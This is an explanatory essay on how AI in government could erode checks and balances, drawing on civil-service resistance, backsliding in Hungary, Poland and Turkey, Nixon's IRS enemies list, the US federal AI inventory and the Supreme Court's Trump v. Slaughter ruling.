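# How AI in government could weaken democratic checks and balances

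## What are checks and balances, and how have elected leaders weakened them before?

Checks and balances are arrangements that let one part of a government limit what another part does. Democratic constitutions usually divide power among three branches. The legislature makes the laws and approves spending, the courts settle disputes about what the laws mean, and the executive (the president or prime minister, the ministries and the agencies) carries the laws out. The executive is by far the largest branch. It employs tax inspectors, police officers, benefit clerks, soldiers and government lawyers, so most of the limits citizens ever need are limits on the executive.

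Governments have started to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of this work, including summarising files, drafting documents and helping to sort cases for investigators, which officials used to do alone. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by a group of American legal scholars, starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the legislature and the courts unless somebody adopts countermeasures. The executive can act as one body, while Congress has to assemble a majority, and the executive also has more tasks to hand over to AI. The scholars are concerned that the existing limits developed when every order needed people to carry it out. They do not oppose AI in government, and some of them want a good deal of it.

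### How a check works

External checks limit the executive from outside, and internal checks limit it from within. Among the external checks, courts can strike down an order, a legislature can withhold money or open an inquiry, reporters can publish what officials hoped to keep secret, and voters can elect someone else.

The main internal check in most democracies is a merit civil service, in which officials win their posts by examination or qualification and keep them when the government changes. A career civil servant of this kind must carry out a minister's lawful instructions, but she does not owe her job to the minister's party and should not lose it for giving unwelcome advice. Many countries add independent agencies, such as an electoral commission or a financial regulator, whose heads serve fixed terms and whom the president or prime minister cannot dismiss over a disagreement. Most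 large US agencies also have an inspector general, who audits the agency from within and investigates wrongdoing. (Both American job protections are now in dispute, through Schedule Policy/Career, a job category created in 2026 whose career staff the government can dismiss at will, and *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the heads of independent agencies.)

A veto point is any step at which someone whose agreement the law requires can stop or delay an action. In Hungary, for example, the three appointed members of the Fiscal Council could block the national budget. The president can dissolve a parliament that fails to pass a budget by the end of March, so the council could, in principle, have helped to bring down an elected majority. Racz (2026), in *A second round in the power fight between Tisza and Fidesz*, a note for investors, reported that the new governing party removed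 this veto by constitutional amendment in July 2026.

These powers check a government only when officials use them. In June 2026, Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, asked the Constitutional Court for an urgent opinion on whether parliament could lawfully remove him by amending the constitution. The court's president called a meeting but had to cancel it because seven judges declared themselves ineligible to vote. The European Conservative's *'Restoring' the Rule of Law*, an article hostile to the new prime minister, Péter Magyar, blamed his threats against the judges. Daily News Hungary, citing the news site Telex, reported that several judges objected to ruling on an amendment that parliament had not yet adopted. In both accounts, the court had the power to meet but did not because too few judges were willing to take part.

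Ordinary officials are checks in the same way, on a smaller scale. Most have some discretion over how, or whether, to apply a rule in a given case, and their superiors cannot watch every decision. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, meaning that it is hard to get someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to do what you want. An official who dislikes an order can object, ask for it in writing, work slowly, talk to a reporter or resign. Lawfare gives several reasons why American officials sometimes resist. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later president's prosecutors may charge them if they agree, and they have their own moral and political convictions.

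The protection comes mainly from the number of officials who have to cooperate. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) considers an executive that wants to quietly use a regulatory agency against its opponents while appearing to act legally. To do this at scale, the executive has to persuade many officers to apply the rules selectively and write consistent justifications. Some will resist, some will do it badly, and any of them may leak. Needing so many people to cooperate also slows programmes that voters asked for, and people have long disagreed about whether this protects democracy or frustrates it.

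### Capture before AI

A leader can get rid of a check by putting an ally in the post or rewriting the rule that gives the post its power. Political scientists call it democratic backsliding when an elected government does this step by step, often lawfully and without a coup. The cases below differ considerably in how many loyal people each required.

In the nineteenth-century United States, starting with Andrew Jackson's presidency (1829–1837), the party that won the White House gave federal jobs to its supporters rather than hiring on merit. This was known as the "spoils system". Customs officers, clerks and postmasters owed their jobs to the party, paid it part of their salaries and worked on its campaigns. The system required a huge number of loyal people. Even during Grover Cleveland's first administration (1885–1889), when reform had already begun, the official in charge of Post Office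 appointments replaced about 40,000 local postmasters.

In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republican Party owed him a government job, fatally shot President James Garfield. Two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which required competitive examinations for certain jobs and barred officials from punishing staff who refused to pay or campaign for a party. The act at first covered only about a tenth of the federal workforce. Later presidents extended it, often just before leaving office and in ways that benefited their own appointees, but Congress did not write a general requirement of cause for dismissal into law until 1912. Patronage corrupted the government, but it did not by itself stop voters from replacing it. The presidency changed parties in 1884, 1888 and 1892 while much of the spoils system was still in place, so a partisan bureaucracy does not necessarily mean the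 end of democracy.

In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament in 2010, enough to amend the constitution without any other party's votes. The new majority gave itself control of nominations to the Constitutional Court, enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and restricted its review of budget and tax laws. A 2010 law let ministries dismiss officials without giving a reason, until the Constitutional Court struck that provision down the next year. Parliament also cut the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed a large part of the senior judiciary. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled against the change in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the leading posts, and few of the displaced court presidents got their posts back.

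András Baka, president of the Supreme Court since 2009, was among those who lost their posts in these years. According to Fair Observer, the government used a 2011 restructuring of the judicial system to remove him before his term ended. Parliament did not need to accuse him of anything, because it could abolish the Supreme Court, create a successor and choose someone else to lead it.

Few posts in Hungary carried vetoes, and their holders served long terms, so a modest number of appointments could constrain a later government. Over sixteen years, the governing party extended its control much further. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski 2026) lists complete control of public media, broad control of commercial outlets, the capture or expulsion of independent universities, and large-scale corruption. These required many willing managers, editors and businessmen. But changing the courts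 and the constitution, which made the rest hard to challenge, mainly required a disciplined parliamentary party.

Poland's Law and Justice party won the presidency and a parliamentary majority in 2015, but not enough seats to amend the constitution. It weakened checks on its power through ordinary laws and, in some cases, by refusing to act. President Andrzej Duda refused to swear in three judges whom the previous parliament had validly elected to the Constitutional Tribunal, and swore in the new majority's choices instead. For a time, the government refused to publish Tribunal rulings that it rejected. A law passed at the end of 2015 replaced competitions for senior civil service posts with direct appointment and ended the contracts of around 1,600 senior officials unless ministers chose to keep them. In 2016, the justice minister also became chief prosecutor. From 2018, parliament instead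 of judges chose fifteen of the twenty-five members of the council that nominates judges.

When parliament lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and the judges returned. Law and Justice lost power in 2023, but Donald Tusk's new coalition lacked the three-fifths majority needed to override a presidential veto, and President Duda blocked its main court reforms. Most of Law and Justice's changes to the courts still stood when he left office in August 2025, and his successor, Karol Nawrocki, had also won with the party's support. The presidential veto, an external check on parliament, had protected the results of the party's earlier capture of the courts.

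The scale was much larger in Turkey. After part of the army attempted a coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors within about a day and later dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, saying it had to root out the religious network it blamed for the coup attempt. A commission later reviewed the dismissals and reinstated roughly 18,000 people out of about 127,000 applications. In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, voters narrowly approved eighteen amendments to the 1982 constitution, creating the presidential system that Turkey still has. The amendments abolished the office of prime minister, let the president appoint ministers and senior officials without parliament's consent, and gave him and the parliamentary majority control over the council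 that appoints and disciplines judges.

The Turkish purge also shows that a government capturing a state still needs people to run it. It can dismiss thousands of judges in a week, but it then needs thousands of new ones, and Turkey filled its courts with recruits who had very little experience. So far, choosing officials for loyalty on this scale has always meant accepting less competent ones.

### Hungary after April 2026

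Orbán lost the election on 12 April 2026 despite sixteen years of institutional capture. Magyar's new party, Tisza, won 54 percent of the vote, which the electoral system converted into 70 percent of the seats. Sadurski points out that Fidesz had turned the same share of votes into nearly 68 percent of the seats in 2022. Orbán's rules favored whichever party came first, which in 2026 was Tisza. Turnout also mattered, rising from just under 70 percent to 79 percent.

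Orbán's appointees remained in office after the election. ICTJ's *Hungary's Parliament Votes to Remove Orban-Appointed President from Office* (2026) reports that Magyar had promised before the election to dismiss the president, the chief prosecutor and the head of the Supreme Court, arguing that Orbán loyalists would probably block a new government's work. In June he announced an amendment aimed at President Sulyok and, by the count in Racz's *A revolt at the Constitutional Court* (2026), seven other senior officials. Magyar's government was worried about these eight officials even though it held more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

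Parliament first passed an amendment in June that limits prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served. *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), by the Polish research institute OSW, which studies Eastern Europe, notes that this in practice bars Orbán from returning to the job. The larger change, the Seventeenth Amendment, passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok* (2026). It ended Sulyok's term and restored a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which removed the court's president, Péter Polt, and three of his colleagues. Sulyok signed it on 18 July and was out of office the next day. *Magyar'dan ilk adım* (Özen, 2026) reported that the chief prosecutor, Gábor Bálint Nagy, resigned within the week, citing political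 pressure. In August, Tisza nominated Baka, the judge whom Orbán had pushed out, for president of the republic.

Hungarians who wanted Orbán's appointees gone disagreed about how to remove them. Supporters of the amendment argue that it also limits the new majority, according to OSW (2026). The Constitutional Court may again elect its own president and review budget and tax laws, and judges have more say over who leads the judiciary. Sulyok argued that the amendment breached the separation of powers and left every future president dependent on whoever held the parliamentary majority. Amnesty International's Hungarian branch thought him unfit for office but, according to bne IntelliNews, said impeachment was the proper way to remove him. The Constitutional Court rejected challenges to both amendments in August. Verfassungsblog's *The Constitutional Court Rejects the Challenges* (2026) explains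 that the court treated the petitions as requests to judge the content of a constitutional amendment, which it may not do, and that several judges dissented.

Amnesty's objection is serious, because a majority that can remove one president with a single sentence can remove the next one too. But the comparison with Poland suggests why Magyar did it. Tusk won an election and then faced the vetoes his predecessors had left behind, whereas Magyar had the votes to abolish those in his way. In both countries, undoing the capture lawfully took at least as much power as the capture itself, and an opposition cannot count on winning two-thirds of a parliament.

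### What governments use AI for now

Elected leaders needed only a vote and a few appointments to disable a court or a budget council, and AI makes little difference to that. But using tax offices, police forces and regulators for partisan ends has always required thousands of cooperative people, and AI might reduce the number needed. How close a government is to needing fewer people depends on what it uses AI for.

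The fullest public list of government AI uses comes from the United States. On 14 April 2026 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises the agencies, published an inventory of 3,611 uses reported for 2025. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the health department reported the most (447), followed by NASA (425) and the Department of Veterans Affairs (367). The Justice Department listed 314, and Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that 170 of those support law enforcement. Much of the rest is office work such as summarising documents, searching records and answering routine questions.

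Press accounts, including Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), report 1,818 federal AI uses deployed or in pilot. That is probably too high. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which rebuilds the list from OMB's file, counts 1,040 deployed and 440 in pilot, or 1,480 together. It also counts 1,479 in preparation and 314 retired. Subtracting these last two groups from the total number of entries leaves 1,818, so the published number seems to include 338 entries that carry none of these four labels.

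The growth figures also need careful reading. Government Executive reported a 105 percent rise over 2024 and Brookings reported 69 percent, because they used different totals for 2024. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had mostly changed what it reported rather than what it did. Entries can also be almost any size. An OMB official said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had given at least one of the big chatbots to 10,000 or more employees.

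The inventory's omissions matter more for checks and balances, because it is least complete where the executive has the most power to watch and coerce people. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report, and other agencies may leave out national security uses. Brookings notes that the inventory also does not cover AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that the administration created in January 2025.

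Agencies classed 445 of the listed uses as "high-impact", a label that requires them to test the system, monitor it and explain how people can appeal. The label applies only if AI output is the "principal basis" for a decision, whereas under the Biden administration's wording it was enough for AI to influence the outcome significantly. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the earlier policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is the principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it plays a part in one. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had dropped out of the riskier class. Nine of them were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, including one that sorts threats reported to FBI field offices. More than 85 percent of the high-impact systems already deployed lacked some of the required information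 about safeguards.

Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) describes the inventory as a transfer of decisions from people to machines on a massive scale. The entries do not yet support that, since most of the systems are unfinished or do clerical work, but some of the smaller ones still deserve attention. FedScoop describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the health department, that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes. Without them, staff in many offices would have had to read those documents, and some would have interpreted the orders narrowly. A president is entitled to have his lawful orders followed, and the tools help with that, but they also remove an opportunity for officials to use their own judgment.

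Most of these systems handle one step and return the result to a person. An AI agent can take an instruction in ordinary language, work out the steps and carry them out on a computer. It can search a database, read what it finds, write and run a program, fill in a form, send the result and correct some of its own mistakes. Agents can also divide a large job among themselves. They still make mistakes, sometimes ones that a person would not. According to Lawfare, AI companies are aiming to build agents that can do any computer-based task as well as a human expert. That would include a large share of what civil servants do.

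Governments differ widely in how much work they plan to give AI agents. South Korea's science ministry has a team building agents for its own staff, and one of the first agents finds AI news and sends colleagues a summary each morning. The United Arab Emirates has a far more ambitious plan. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt it. On 25 November the cabinet approved a strategy and a shared platform, FedAI. The targets include training 80,000 federal employees and at least halving the time government operations take (Gokulan, 2026, *UAE's next AI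 leap*).

The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies without political parties, so the plan cannot show how AI agents affect the limits on an elected government, though it may show whether a state can run this way at all. The accompanying law is more cautious than the announcement. Al Amir (2026), in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, reported in December that a new decree lets federal bodies use AI in making decisions but forbids AI systems to exercise discretionary powers. Agencies must tell people when AI played a substantive part in a decision with legal consequences for them, and people keep their existing rights to object and appeal. The decree also requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. The cabinet, which set the two-year target, will write the detailed regulations and decide how much oversight is proportionate.

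## Is the power of officials to delay and refuse a protection or a defect?

The Emirati decree reserves discretionary powers for humans. Whether a democracy should want the same depends on how its officials use their discretion, which people have argued about since long before AI.

James Madison gave the classic case for friction in Federalist 51, one of the essays that urged New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution in 1788. He argued that elections are the main control on a government, but that experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted to divide power among officeholders who each had the means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that liberty would not depend on their virtue. Most of the essay is about the branches of government, but Madison noted that lower offices were also arranged to check one another.

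The political scientist George Tsebelis made the idea more exact in *Veto Players* (2002). A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. Since a change can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the present policy, adding one can shrink the range of possible changes or leave it the same, but never widen it. A new player who wants exactly what an existing one wants adds no constraint, so a leader can remove a check without abolishing the post by filling it with an ally. Having many veto players can make a policy hard to change whether it is good or bad, so it can protect a fair electoral law but also a bad tax code.

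A benefit clerk is not a veto player in this strict sense, since no law requires her consent. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) explains why she has power anyway. Teachers, police officers and welfare workers have more cases than they can handle, and supervisors see little of what they do. They have to decide whom to help first, whom to believe and what to overlook, and Lipsky argued that these decisions add up to the policy the public gets. He also observed that overworked staff ration their attention and often favour the clients who are easiest to deal with. A clerk can therefore use her discretion to soften a harsh rule or to apply a fair one unfairly.

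### The case against friction

A few weeks after Madison wrote, Alexander Hamilton in effect answered him in Federalist 70. He argued that good government needs "energy in the executive", meaning the ability to decide and act quickly, and that this requires one person in charge. He also thought a single executive would be easier to hold to account, because people who share a decision can blame each other for it. The same problem arises when an agency doesn't carry out a policy, because voters can't easily tell whether the president dropped it or his staff quietly blocked it.

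Nicholas Bagley, a law professor at the University of Michigan, made a related complaint about legal procedure in "The Procedure Fetish" (2019). He argued that an agency's legitimacy depends at least as much on how well it does its job as on the procedures it follows. American lawyers tend to assume that more hearings, written reasons and review make agencies more legitimate and harder for industry to capture. But extra procedure often helps the organised groups that can afford to fight at every step, and anyone who benefits when the government does nothing.

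Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on government technology in the Obama White House, argued from experience in *Recoding America* (2023). In 2020 she helped lead a team that California's governor sent to the state's unemployment agency, where more than a million claims had piled up during the pandemic. The staff were following decades of accumulated rules, so intricate that one claims processor still called himself the new guy after seventeen years. The resulting delay was unintended, not an act of resistance, and it did not protect anyone's liberty.

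Another objection is that an unelected career official who quietly defeats an elected president's policy has overruled the voters. The US government now has a rule against what it calls "policy resistance". Even scholars who admire such officials accept part of this objection. Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2021), in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage*, write that officials who put their own values above those of elected leaders may undermine democratic norms. The Lawfare scholars, who worry about an executive strengthened by AI, also see significant benefits in a president who can carry out his programme.

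Much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish between several kinds of conduct. An official who refuses to break the law is doing her duty. If she argues against a lawful order that she thinks unwise, the minister still decides. But if she pretends to obey and then deliberately loses the file, she has made the decision herself and hidden it from everyone who could correct her. These distinctions are hard to apply because governments rarely label their orders unlawful, and officials and ministers often disagree in good faith about which orders are unlawful.

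Pahlka and Bagley object to friction that slows everything, good or bad. The case for letting officials refuse depends on the narrower claim that they resist abuses much more than they resist ordinary policy.

### Nixon's list and the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, provides one of the best-documented tests. The House Judiciary Committee's *Statement of Information* (1974), compiled for the impeachment inquiry into President Richard Nixon, sets out the memos and sworn statements. A 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments, according to the journal Tax Notes, so the White House had few official ways to influence the agency except through the commissioner.

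Nixon's first IRS commissioner was Randolph Thrower. In 1970 the White House wanted him to put John Caulfield, a presidential security aide, in charge of the enforcement branch of the alcohol, tobacco and firearms division, and to take that branch out of the normal chain of command. Thrower said he would resign first, and the White House gave up. In January 1971 he asked to see the president, to warn him that any hint of political influence over the IRS would damage the administration and the revenue system. Nixon did not think a meeting necessary, and Thrower resigned. Nixon wanted a successor who would "go after our enemies and not go after our friends", according to Tax Notes. He appointed Johnnie Walters, whom the attorney general had recommended as someone who would cooperate.

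On 11 September 1972, eight weeks before the presidential election, the White House counsel, John Dean, gave Walters a list of people who worked for or gave money to George McGovern, the Democratic candidate, and asked the IRS to investigate them. The list had 575 names according to *Investigation Indicates IRS Resisted Political Pressure* (Feinsilber, 1973) and 579 according to Time's *More Evidence*. Walters told Dean that an investigation would be disastrous for the IRS and the administration. Two days later he showed the list to his superior, Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters put it in his office safe. On 25 September Dean telephoned to ask whether the IRS could at least gather information on fifty, sixty or seventy of the names. Walters went back to Shultz, and they again agreed to do nothing.

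Dean had already told Nixon, on 15 September, that Walters was a disappointment. Nixon said that Walters would be out after the election and that he wanted no holdovers from earlier administrations left at the agency. Walters left in the spring of 1973, but by that summer Congress was investigating, and in July he handed over the list. The staff of a joint congressional tax committee reported in December that they had found no evidence that White House pressure led the IRS to screen anyone on the list. The people listed had been audited about twice as often as was normal for their income. According to Feinsilber, the staff explained that such people claim more entertainment expenses and other deductions that attract auditors.

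Caulfield got other requests through by going round the commissioners to an assistant commissioner, Vernon Acree, who gave him tax information about the evangelist Billy Graham, the actor John Wayne and several other entertainers. When the White House wanted an audit of Robert Greene, a reporter who had written about a friend of Nixon's, Acree told Caulfield that an anonymous letter could trigger one, and later that someone had sent such a letter. But the IRS never audited Greene, and Caulfield testified that he and Acree decided to ignore a later request for three or four more audits.

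The IRS also had a unit that investigated political activists. Time reported that it compiled financial information on some 1,025 organisations and 4,300 individuals, on the left and the right, and that eight organisations lost their tax-exempt status as a result. Thrower, who had threatened to resign over Caulfield, advised the White House to limit knowledge of the unit. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into intelligence abuses, heard that the third commissioner, Donald Alexander, abolished it in 1973.

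The two men who refused were Nixon's own appointees rather than career officials, and the list never reached an ordinary auditor. Career staff probably mattered indirectly. Dean complained in a memo that sensitive requests to the IRS met with "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". Auditing hundreds of prominent Democrats would have involved many people who could have revealed it, which may be part of why Walters expected a disaster. But neither Walters nor Shultz reported Dean's request to the Justice Department, and the list stayed secret until investigators from Congress asked about it.

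### What officials in Brazil say they would do

Most of the systematic evidence comes from Brazil, because researchers there could question career officials during the presidencies of Michel Temer (2016–2018) and Jair Bolsonaro (2019–2022). Officials may lie if asked directly whether they would sabotage their own government, so in *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage in Times of Democratic Backsliding*, Guedes-Neto and Peters (2021) used a list experiment with municipal employees during the handover from Temer to Bolsonaro.

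In a list experiment, researchers divide people at random into two groups. One group sees four statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents say how many statements apply to them, but not which. If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.4 (invented figures), about 40 percent of the second group must have counted the sensitive statement, although nobody can tell who did. Guedes-Neto and Peters found officials willing both to shirk and to sabotage when told to carry out policies that restrict rights such as press freedom. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) ran two list experiments with 557 federal treasury attorneys under what they call a far-right president, and found that many were willing to shirk and fewer to sabotage.

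Schuster and colleagues surveyed federal officials online in 2017. They invited 26,616 people, of whom 3,999 responded and about 1,700 completed the relevant questions. Respondents imagined being convinced that a policy management insisted on was against the public interest and could do serious harm, then said how often they would react in various ways.

| Reaction | Share answering "often" or "always or almost always" |
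|---|---|
| Try to persuade management to stop | 64.3% |
| Privately urge colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Quit | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it within the agency | 24.4% |

So most officials would object openly, and only a minority would disobey. Officials were less willing to sabotage if they thought they could easily be dismissed or if their superiors watched them closely. On the combined measure, 11 percent of those who would often quit were willing to sabotage, compared with 3 percent of those who would stay. If a government can wait, the officials most willing to resist may therefore leave.

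These are all statements of intent. Guedes-Neto (2026), in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*, warns that officials who resist face consequences, so fewer may sabotage a policy in daily work than the surveys suggest. The surveys also let respondents decide for themselves what is harmful. An official who thought a conservation rule harmful could have given Schuster and colleagues the same answers as one who thought a censorship order harmful. This problem is harder to avoid with most governments than with Temer's, which the researchers chose partly because he had come to power through a disputed impeachment, faced evidence of corruption and had an approval rating of 3 percent in some polls.

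### Twenty officials or one system

It matters whether many people or one AI system do the work, because each additional person is another who could refuse. If an order needs 20 officials, and each refuses with probability 0.1 independently of the others, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

Now suppose that 20 copies of one AI system do the same work and, because they share the same training and instructions, either all comply or all refuse. If the system refuses one order in ten, the other nine meet no refusal. The average is two refusals per order in both cases, but the human refusals are spread over most orders, while the AI refusals all fall on one order in ten. Whether AI systems would refuse an unlawful order at all is a separate question. Schneier and Sanders (2025) make the same point in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*. They write that discretion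 now belongs to many people, most of whom outlast a president, whereas one changed instruction could redirect a whole automated benefits system. They accept that this could also help a new government quickly do what its voters asked for.

The 12 percent figure is too low because it assumes that officials decide independently. Suppose that half of all offices have a compliant culture in which nobody ever refuses, and that in the other half each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.1, but the chance of no refusal rises from 12 percent to about 51 percent. Colleagues do influence each other in practice. Costa Silveira and five co-authors gave hypothetical cases to 2,481 Brazilian federal officials, in an experiment described in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Support from colleagues and professional associations made officials more willing to resist openly, and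 disagreement among colleagues made them less willing to resist in silence. Officials in the same office can therefore comply or resist together, somewhat like copies of one AI system.

Leaders can also replace the people who refuse. If a president can replace each refuser once, with someone who also refuses with probability 0.1, the chance that all 20 officials comply rises to about 82 percent. It rises further if he picks the replacements for loyalty. The calculation leaves out the time this takes. Nixon decided to remove Walters in September 1972, and Walters was still there the following spring. Haldeman, the White House chief of staff, said that officials had often left even unprotected staff in place because they had no replacements. AI could remove that obstacle, since a government that can automate a post does not have to recruit for it.

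A single refusal does not always stop an order, either. Walters could block the list because it had to pass through him. But if 20 auditors are each told to audit ten of the government's opponents and one refuses, the other 19 still carry out 190 audits, and her refusal matters mainly if she tells someone.

The same arithmetic applies to lawful policy. If each of the 20 officials refuses one lawful order in fifty, a third of lawful orders meet at least one refusal. If each refuses one unlawful order in ten, 88 percent of unlawful orders meet at least one. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how many abuses a government attempts, how much harm each would do and how easily the government can get past a mistaken refusal. The trade-off looks good for tax audits of political opponents, but would be terrible for unemployment claims in a pandemic. This favours protecting refusal where the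 state can punish or spy on people, and removing obstacles where it mainly pays benefits and issues permits, although cutting off someone's benefits can be a punishment too.

### Would a state that needs fewer people listen to them less?

Beyond whether officials would stop a particular order, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* what happens to a government's motives when it needs fewer people. They argue that states serve their citizens both because citizens can vote, protest and sue and because the state depends on them for taxes, soldiers and staff. This dependence is easy to overlook because no state has ever been free of it. Even a dictator needs people to run his police, so he cannot antagonise them too much.

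On their account, AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. If AI systems do much of the work in an economy, the government can live on the profits they generate and has less reason to keep its people educated and productive. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer police officers and soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems draft and interpret the law, citizens may struggle to understand it or use it against the state. Governments would have ordinary reasons to adopt AI for these tasks, including lower costs, competition with other countries and a wish for staff who don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Elections could continue, but governments would find it easier to ignore or weaken them.

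Thrower's warning to Nixon is a small example of this dependence. He had a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to keep politics out of the IRS. The agency could collect most of its revenue only because most Americans paid without being forced, and it might have lost that cooperation if it had become known for pursuing the president's enemies.

Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxing its people, and can buy the loyalty of its elites and army. Political scientists disagree about how far oil itself makes states authoritarian. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the effect appears after the 1970s, when governments took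 control of their oil from foreign companies. Norway was a settled democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one.

Dependence also cannot be the only reason governments listen to people. Pensioners do little paid work and do not serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. That suggests elections can protect people whom the state does not need, at least while it still needs many others. Nobody has seen a democracy in which the state needs hardly anyone, and the unfinished projects and clerical tools in the federal AI inventory indicate that the federal government is still a long way from that.

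## Could AI give a president direct control of the whole bureaucracy?

A government could rely less on its staff's judgment by using AI to supervise them, even if it doesn't replace them. In the United States, this has become possible at the same time as a change in constitutional law has given the president more power to dismiss the people he supervises.

Unitary executive theory holds that the US Constitution gives the president control of everyone who exercises executive power. Its supporters cite the opening of Article II, which vests "the executive Power" in one president. They argue that officials who enforce the law are using the president's power, so the president must be able to tell them how to use it and dismiss them if they refuse. The debate has mostly been about dismissal, because the Constitution sets out how senior officials are appointed but, apart from impeachment, not how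 they can be removed.

### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

In 1920 President Woodrow Wilson's administration dismissed Frank Myers, the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal in *Myers v. United States* (1926). Chief Justice William Howard Taft, a former president, wrote that a president who has to carry out the laws must be able to remove the people who carry them out for him.

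Nine years later, however, a unanimous Court upheld a limit on the president's power to remove officials, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt had alleged none of these. After Humphrey died, his estate sued for his pay. The Court reasoned that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president alone.

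Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern, run by boards whose members serve fixed terms and often come from both parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes how justices, starting in the 1980s, cast doubt on the 1935 reasoning without overruling it. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Court struck down for-cause removal protection for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's single director but left it in place for multi-member boards.

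In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, telling them their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts based his majority opinion largely on accountability. He took up Hamilton's argument for a single accountable executive and added that a president cannot fairly answer for people he cannot fire. He quoted Madison, who told the First Congress in 1789 that a "chain of dependence" should run from the lowest officers up to the president, and from him to the public. Roberts also denied that independent agencies had ever been free of politics, arguing that an agency that does not need to please the president often ends up more obedient to Congress.

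Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, agreed that accountability matters, but wrote that the Constitution also values stability and impartial administration, and that Congress and presidents had balanced these aims for well over a century. She argued that firing members at will was not the only way to hold an agency to account. The president already chose the FTC's chair, influenced its budget and could remove a member who neglected the job. Its priorities had changed from Bush to Obama to Trump to Biden. She pointed out that a rule requiring members from both parties means little if the president can dismiss every member from the other party.

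Roberts's argument works best for decisions that voters notice. Voters can punish a president for dropping a case against a famous company, but they will never hear about most of what a commission does, and they get one vote every four years on all of it. Elections in general have this weakness, though, and unelected commissioners do not fix it.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the power it had given the president. Congress had allowed independent agencies to write rules and judge disputes as well as enforce the law, perhaps because it expected them to stay outside the president's control. A company out of favour with the White House might survive an investigation by one regulator, he wrote, but a president can now coordinate investigations by several. Congress granted these powers by simple majority, but would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take them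 back, because the president could veto the bill.

The Court made one exception on the same day, for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that, by five votes to four, the justices held that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors from dismissal at will, since the first national banks, which the founding generation created, had also been free of presidential control. In August 2025 Trump had tried to remove one governor, Lisa Cook, over an allegation that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. The majority let her stay while she contests the removal, because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to respond. They did not decide whether the allegation, if true, would justify removing her.

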